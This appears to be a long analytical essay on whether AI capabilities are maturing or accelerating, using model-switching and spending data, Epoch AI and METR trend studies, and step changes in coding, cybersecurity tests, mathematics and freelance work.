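Switching models is very easy for them, so it doesn't prove that the new model is much better. High-volume customers on Vercel use more than 30 models on average, according to its *AI Gateway Production Index* for May, so some of the turnover must be experimentation.

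Lower prices explain some of the switching, but the July data suggest they can't explain all of it. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. Demirer and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 at nearly identical prices. New Sonnet models took their customers mainly from older Sonnets. People who move to a newer version at the same price presumably think it is better or expect it to be.

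Withdrawals of old models matter less to developers than to ChatGPT users. Willison (2026) published figures from the payments company Ramp on what companies spent on each Claude model in July. Companies were still paying for Opus 4.5, which was eight months old. They spent four times as much on Opus 4.6, released in February, as on Opus 4.7, released in April. They spent four times as much again on Opus 4.8, released in May, as on Opus 4.6. So some companies skip a release and wait for the next, much as phone owners do.

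Developers should also switch models less over time, according to a theory that a16z, Moore's firm, calls the "Cinderella glass slipper" effect. In this theory, customers try model after model until one solves their problem, then stay with it. Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in the Azure data. By mid-2025, half of the companies used several models in a given month, but most of those put more than 90% of their usage into one. A company that concentrates its usage this way can still change its main model every few months, and many on OpenRouter evidently did, since none of the ten most popular models there in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier.

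All this counts against the view that AI models are a mature product, at least for developers, but not against Malik's argument. Network engineers kept comparing optical equipment long after the public forgot about it, and developers have the same role in AI.

### Spending on the strongest models

Developers may be changing models often without wanting the strongest ones, according to The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, from October 2026. Ramp's data on business customers support this and show where the money went instead.

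In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the economist Ara Kharazian reports that after about a month Claude Fable 5, then the record holder, accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens these customers bought from OpenAI and 23% of the revenue. Kharazian concluded that there is an upper limit on what businesses will pay for performance. Fable 5's share of spending was still about 11% in late August, according to Fortune (2026).

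Fable 5 had an unusually difficult start, though. The US government limited its release in June, and *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) also mentions data retention rules from the Trump administration. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Sol. From late July customers could also buy Claude Opus 5 for half the price of Fable 5, and they soon spent more on Opus 5. The two models are less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index. These customers seem to have noticed the difference in quality and decided it wasn't worth double the price.

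By September the shift had spread beyond one model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) counts Opus, Fable and Sol as frontier models and puts their share of tokens at 45%, down from 53% in August but still higher than at the start of July. Some companies had set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. A manager looking at the bill made that choice, so it provides little evidence about whether employees could tell the models apart. The price businesses actually paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68, and Kharazian told Fortune that buyers were starting to treat tokens more like a commodity.

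Spending per employee among the heaviest users also fell in August, by 9.7%. Kharazian thinks summer holidays may explain part of that, and the wider decline didn't last. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total business spending on AI reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September. That is slow growth for an industry whose customers were rapidly increasing their token use. It is consistent with many buyers now choosing the second-best model, and also with that model having become very good.

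### Ordinary chatbot users

Unlike developers and finance departments, most people who use a chatbot never choose a model, so their habits can't show how much they value a new one.

The few figures on which models people choose suggest that most don't look for the strongest one. In August 2025 Sam Altman wrote that before GPT-5, only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day. They were paying for access to o3, which was far better at hard problems, but some probably disliked waiting for its slower answers. After GPT-5's router began choosing models for users, the figure rose to 24% among Plus subscribers and from under 1% to 7% among free users. Many people therefore began using a much stronger kind of model without deciding to.

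People may still benefit from improvements they don't notice. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up 54% from a year earlier. We would expect this kind of growth if Malik is right that AI is becoming more useful while individual models attract less attention. But the total would also rise if more people started using chatbots and each user benefited no more than before.

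## Whether measured capability is slowing or speeding up

Users can lose interest in new models whether progress has stalled or is very fast, so judging the pace requires test scores. Phones matured when each year's gain became smaller than the last. If AI models are maturing the same way, their yearly gains in measured capability should be shrinking. Models could instead be improving by the same amount each year, or by more.

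### Epoch AI's trend studies

The most systematic public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves of score against time.

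| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | a steady pace |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and others | a jump or a new pace with reasoning models |
| Line with a possible break | up to two straight pieces | a change of pace at some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | slight, continuing acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | the pace rises by the same amount each year |
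| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | the pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | the pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | the score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Only the second and third curves could have shown a slowdown, and the list contains no S-curve. The study could therefore distinguish steady progress from acceleration better than it could detect a plateau.

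A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually match past scores more closely, even if it is only matching noise. Epoch AI therefore ranked the curves by how well they predicted later scores, mainly by their typical error over the following six months. It fitted each curve to an early part of the data, predicted what came next, added one more observation and repeated the process. It also left out individual models to see whether the ranking depended on them.

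Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so progress may have sped up once or may still have been accelerating.

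When each release counts as one data point, frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with scores filled in for every day between releases, and its main conclusions didn't change.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so the acceleration they share may not extend to other kinds of work.

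In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the result for the index only. The record score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the newer trend line is also nearly 5 points above the older one, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace.

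An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a smaller difference, with gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. The two studies nearly agree on the recent pace but differ on the earlier pace, mainly because they start at different times. The earlier analysis included models from late 2021 and 2022, such as DeepMind's Gopher at 104 points and GPT-3.5 at 119, so its first period includes the steep climb to GPT-4. The September update starts with GPT-4, so its first period begins with the flat year that followed. The update also separates models by type, whereas the earlier analysis looked for the date when the highest score across all models began rising at a different rate.

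The figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on that flat year. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. This overstates the pace somewhat, because Claude 3 Opus was below the trend line and GPT-4.5 above it. Still, the rise suggests that non-reasoning models were also improving faster by then, and that the change in 2024 was less abrupt than it looks when comparing 14 points a year with 6.

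### A steady pace since late 2024

A straight line after September 2024 means the record has gained about the same number of points each year. On this scale, progress sped up once and then kept its new pace. A simple way to test this is to compare the average rates before and after GPT-5. Epoch AI's scores also show how much the answer depends on the starting model.

| Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
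|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 14.8 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 11.5 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 | 16.3 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro | 14.8 | GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 18.2 | 1.2 |

These scores can show a 30% acceleration or a 9% slowdown, depending only on which models mark the ends of the periods. Moving the dividing line from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, which came two months later and scored 0.3 points higher, turns a small slowdown into a speedup. The fairest reading is a roughly steady pace. None of the comparisons shows the yearly gain shrinking to a small fraction of what it was, as it would for a mature product.

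### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon approaches the question from another direction. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = σ(β · (log H − log T)),

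where T is the human time for a task and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon. When T equals H, the term in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

That 50% is an average over different tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they can do. METR's human testers start without knowing the project, so an employee who knows it well would probably need less time.

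If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows as

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d), or log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The second form is the equation of a straight line with a slope of 1/d, which is why exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With a doubling time of four months, a one-hour horizon becomes eight hours after one year and 64 hours after two. The horizon grows by 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second, yet the slope on the chart is constant. On such a chart, a curve can flatten slightly even while the horizon grows by more hours every year.

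### Doubling times from seven months to 3.6

METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170 and reported how the doubling time changes with the starting year.

| Task set | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
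|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original | 2024 onwards | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

Measuring from 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by almost half on the same tasks. Real acceleration can cause this, but a shorter period also contains fewer models, so one unusually strong or weak model has more influence on the result. Switching to METR's new tasks shortens the doubling time by another fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without strict rules for choosing tasks.

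The revision also raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered its estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore grew from about 25-fold to about 61-fold. That may make it larger than the 36-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but METR did not retest GPT-3. METR changed these numbers again in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its calculations.

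By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. A time horizon is the task length at which a model starts failing more often than it succeeds, so METR can't locate it precisely without enough tasks that the model fails. The January revision had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the test "nearly saturated" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

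METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and says those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results, which are that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

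Results on the longer tasks mainly confirm that fast exponential growth continued into 2026. They give a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, roughly half the seven months in METR's first study. But the original tasks already gave 109 days for models from 2024 onwards, and January's tasks gave 89, so the new figure doesn't show a further acceleration. The change from 89 to 110 days is weak evidence of a slowdown because the tasks changed at the same time. Some news reports compared the new figure with a doubling time of four months in the "original" chart, but the four-month figure matches METR's January estimate for models since 2023, not its first study.

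In January, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with about a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. The long-term trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, already had a time horizon of about one working week, or 40 hours at the usual length. The new tasks make this an imperfect test of the forecast, but the result is much higher than the older trend implied.

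### How reliable the doubling time is

The time horizon of any single model is quite uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis without assuming that the times humans took to complete the tasks were exact. If those times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

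The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

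METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

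GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, was near the start of this easy stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, had passed it by February 2025. Some of the rapid doubling in between probably reflects how easy gains were on that part of the scale, and later doublings were harder. If models have kept doubling their time horizon at the same rate since, their underlying ability has been growing faster than it did in 2024. This correction makes a recent slowdown less likely, but it also means the fast doubling times from 2024 onwards don't measure progress alone.

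### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest claim of recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

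The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with public ones. The test for acceleration fits one straight line before a certain date and another after it, then divides the second slope by the first:

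acceleration = b₂ / b₁.

METR estimated that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. All of these indicate a faster pace, although 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from a steady one.

METR concluded overall that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, as AP (2026) also reported. But the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and much less is known about the pace on messier work.

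The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gain. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that the companies' scores don't measure quite the same thing. Either way, 1.4 is the better guide to the field as a whole, because 1.9 describes only Anthropic, which may have been catching up.

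Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then gained about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. But if the second period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.3. Much of the apparent acceleration in these scores therefore depends on Fable 5, a larger model from a more expensive tier.

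METR also used scores from unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated ratio of the recent pace to the earlier pace from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of public models, because they have the same dates. If so, they add less independent evidence than two new models would. The recent line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025.

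METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup by helping Anthropic's researchers, but it considers this figure very uncertain. The 80% refers only to progress above the earlier pace, not to all progress at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation. According to Lorica, other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

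Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for these judgements. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to say where redactions had affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The claim about causes is therefore much harder to judge than the 1.9 figure, for which there is at least a published chart.

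METR does not appear to have set out to find acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected much. Anthropic's own documents also point to acceleration, though the company had a financial interest in appearing to grow fast. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration. It defines this as progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings already meet that definition. Cotra did not work on the study or see the redacted parts.

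METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Equal points and tuning to benchmarks

All these comparisons assume that equal steps on a scale represent equal progress, but a scale can rank models correctly without meeting that assumption. Suppose the best models of four successive years score 10, 20, 30 and 40. Squaring the scores or taking their square roots keeps the models in the same order but changes the trend. With the squares, which are 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, progress appears to accelerate. With the square roots, which are about 3.2, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.3, it appears to slow down.

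The index and the time horizon are less arbitrary than this example. Index points describe how the odds of success change on a benchmark, and time horizons are measured in human working time. The two agree fairly well. If five index points double the time horizon, then 14 points a year imply a doubling about every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's January estimate for models since 2023. This match is only limited confirmation, because Epoch AI derived the conversion from METR's time horizons, and both methods assume a logistic curve. Because a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in hours, people can look at the same models and see either steady or explosive progress.

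Companies could distort all the measures at once by training models on tasks that resemble the tests, which raises scores more than it improves other work. The steady trend on WeirdML is a hint that this may have happened, although Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks whether it passes certain tests.

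Naam's comparison with companies' internal data shows how large the difference can be. A conversion from the index implies that the best public models on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks works out at about 12 minutes, and Google's at about 9 minutes. Part of this gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matches the models, the gap is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

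A gap of constant size would not change the doubling time, so benchmarks overstate the pace only if the gap is widening. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure has grown so slowly. Those four months of OpenAI data are the best evidence in these studies that progress is slower than the headline trends suggest.

### What would have to be wrong for a slowdown

For measured capability to be slowing down, several findings would have to be wrong or already out of date:

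- The record on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady pace since September 2024.
- METR's time horizon is still doubling in less than four months, even on longer tasks.
- Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 than before, under every analysis METR tried.

These findings support one another less than they seem to, because all three rely heavily on tasks with clear answers. They could all be right even if progress is slowing on work that is harder to check. But a general slowdown, like the one in phones, should have shown up on these tests too.

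The newest models don't show a slowdown either. On the Artificial Analysis index in mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (roughly 62 points, adjusted for the change of scale since September) and Gemini 4 Carbon (60). OpenAI's best public model scored about 11 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, although part of that gain came from moving to a more expensive tier.

The data in Epoch AI's September study end before these models were released, but the models can still be compared with its trend line. On that trend, a new record on 19 November should score about 168.3, with a 90% interval from 164.7 to 174.4. This interval is too wide to reveal a recent change quickly. If the pace had halved in June, the expected score on that date would be only about 3 points lower, still inside the interval. Even a slowdown that large would take about six months to fall clearly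 outside it.

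## Where new models gain new abilities and where they do not

An index averages over many tasks, so a steady rise doesn't show whether a new model can do anything earlier ones couldn't. After about 2013, new phones rarely let people do anything new. Several AI models released since November 2025 have brought step changes, mostly in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, and lately in some freelance work. Models have improved much less at judging which ideas are worth pursuing and at learning from their own experience.

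### How a small gain can make a task possible

Many useful tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

On a test of single steps, an improvement from 95% to 99% is a gain of only 4 points. The same improvement more than doubles the success rate on the 20-step task. On the 100-step task, the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding more than a third of the time.

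How often a model must succeed to be useful depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a person needs time T to do a task alone and time c to check the model's attempt, and does the task by hand if the attempt failed. If the model succeeds with probability s, the expected time is

c + (1 − s) · T,

which is less than T only when s is greater than c/T. For a one-hour task that takes 15 minutes to check, the model has to succeed more than a quarter of the time. If the task has 20 steps, a model with 90% reliability per step turns the hour into 68 minutes, so using it wastes time. With 95% the job takes 53 minutes, and with 99% it takes 26.

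A model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, so real steps are not independent. If it catches a share r of its errors, its effective reliability per step is p + (1 − p) · r. A model that gets 90% of steps right at first and catches 90% of its errors reaches 99%. Its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%, even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

A model's 50% time horizon can be much longer than the tasks it can complete reliably. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Ord in which METR's data fit a constant risk of failure per unit of time. Under that assumption, a model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time, roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra, would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time. For 99% reliability, the tasks could last only about 35 minutes. The paper itself gives a slightly larger drop,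 putting the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar.

### The older dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers argued about much the same effect in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion weights scored sharply higher.

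Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit unless every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its score on four-digit answers is roughly p⁴, which stays near zero until p is fairly high. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, the models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also made image models seem to gain sudden abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

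Schaeffer and colleagues explained the jumps well, but the jumps still matter to users. An account number with one wrong digit is useless to someone making a bank transfer, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for that person, and the improvement really is sudden. The smoother measure is more useful to forecasters because it may show a new ability coming while the success rate is still close to zero.

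### Three changes in a programmer's work

Simon Willison, a programmer who has reviewed language models for years, says in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) that new models are usually incremental improvements, but that now and then one "crosses an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". In November, he listed three such moments in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026).

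The first was November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was already nine months old, but Willison had corrected it so often that it did not clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was usually right. *November Inflection* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website about software, describes a programmer who stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades. Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

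Willison notes that many programmers tried the new tools over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work in January, which partly explains why the change was so sudden. The scores on Epoch AI's index fit his account only partly, because Opus 4.5 was a clear advance on that index but GPT-5.1 was not. The improvement he describes in GPT-5.1 may have come from its Codex versions for programming, which OpenAI released the same month.

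The second change came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison says a user can give a model like this a goal and the necessary tools, then let it solve the problem by brute force. When he asked Fable 5 to help with a display fault in a web browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and its own logging server to find the cause. In November he gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres. Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points higher on the index than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had offered its customers twelve days earlier. It beat the previous record by only 0.8 points, so by that measure the release could look incremental.

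The third change, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and games. In August, Willison asked Fable 5 to build a game about raccoons planning a robbery. The result looked like a game but played badly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's version became dull after 90 seconds. In a talk on 25 September, he reassured his audience that designing a fun game still took a human. Less than a month later, he told Opus 5.5 to make another game "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours playing and rebalancing it, and Willison found the new version deeply entertaining.

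All this is the opinion of one enthusiastic user who judged the results himself. But he had tried the same kind of task with earlier models and said publicly that they failed, so his change of mind is stronger evidence than a first impression would be. He also doesn't call every new model a leap. Although he has used Fable 5.2 to finish projects he had put off for years, he is still unsure whether it is a fourth turning point or "just another incremental improvement".

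### Cybersecurity

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the clearest recent step change in a controlled test. Both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had never done so. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

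The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra is only about 4 points above Sol, which should correspond to a time horizon about 1.7 times as long. If errors became rarer by the same factor, a chain of steps that Sol completed 5% of the time would succeed about 18% of the time. Going from 5% to 95% would require errors to be about 58 times rarer, so a general improvement of 4 points can't explain the result. Either Astra improved far more at this kind of work than at others, or it became much better at recovering from failed attempts. Astra also belongs to a higher tier than Sol, so it is not simply Sol's replacement.

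There are signs of a similar change outside test networks. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. Some of these organisations had been using Mythos to search their own software. The count also depends on how hard people looked, but searching with a model is only worthwhile if the model is good at finding flaws.

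### Open problems in mathematics

In August 2025, OpenAI advertised GPT-5's score on a math competition for high school students. The next year, AI settled several problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

| Month in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | disproved |
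| July | Jacobian conjecture, on when certain algebraic maps can be reversed | false in three or more dimensions |
| August | share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros on the critical line | proved to be above 66%, up from about 42% |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with a smooth external force | can break down in finite time |
| December | invariant subspace problem, on operators in infinite-dimensional space | answered no, with a counterexample |
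| December | smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, on the shape of spheres | disproved |

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports the May result, and the mathematician Terence Tao explains the July result in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the August and September results. The sources for December are *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

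Tao commented that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The result is therefore hard to explain by computing power alone, although the models do use a great deal of it. For the August result, an Anthropic employee without mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved the partial result in the table. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote 31 million tokens. OpenAI's run on the fluid equations used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens.

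These are step changes in what the strongest systems can do, but an ordinary subscriber can't buy a run of that size. Companies also choose which successes to announce, and without a list of the problems their models failed to solve, nobody can tell how often such a run works.

Gusev and Bernal Neira used publicly available models to run groups of ordinary coding agents. They gave the groups a topic in optimisation theory or physical science, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the researchers expected a full review to take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for almost two months, so the ability existed before the researchers noticed it. They judge much of the output to be the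 kind of incremental progress that makes up most scientists' work, and they don't yet know how much of the output is new.

Success on famous problems also measures only part of mathematics. In September, 25 Fields Medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it has no such test for whether the proof helps people understand the subject better.

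### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a useful comparison because people judge the results. It uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September, each scored about 21%. The best score is now more than 16 times what it was 13 months earlier, and about half of that increase came with Fable 5.2. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 is only a few points ahead of Opus 5.5.

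At a 2.5% success rate, a client would have had to reject 39 of 40 attempts. Now that the rate is 41%, trying the model first saves time whenever checking its work takes less than about 41% of the time the job would take without it. That makes the model useful for many projects, even though it still fails on most. Part of the gain may come from the improvement in 3D modelling that Willison noticed, because several of the fields depend on it.

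### Tests of judgment

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks with no answer a computer can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September test of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

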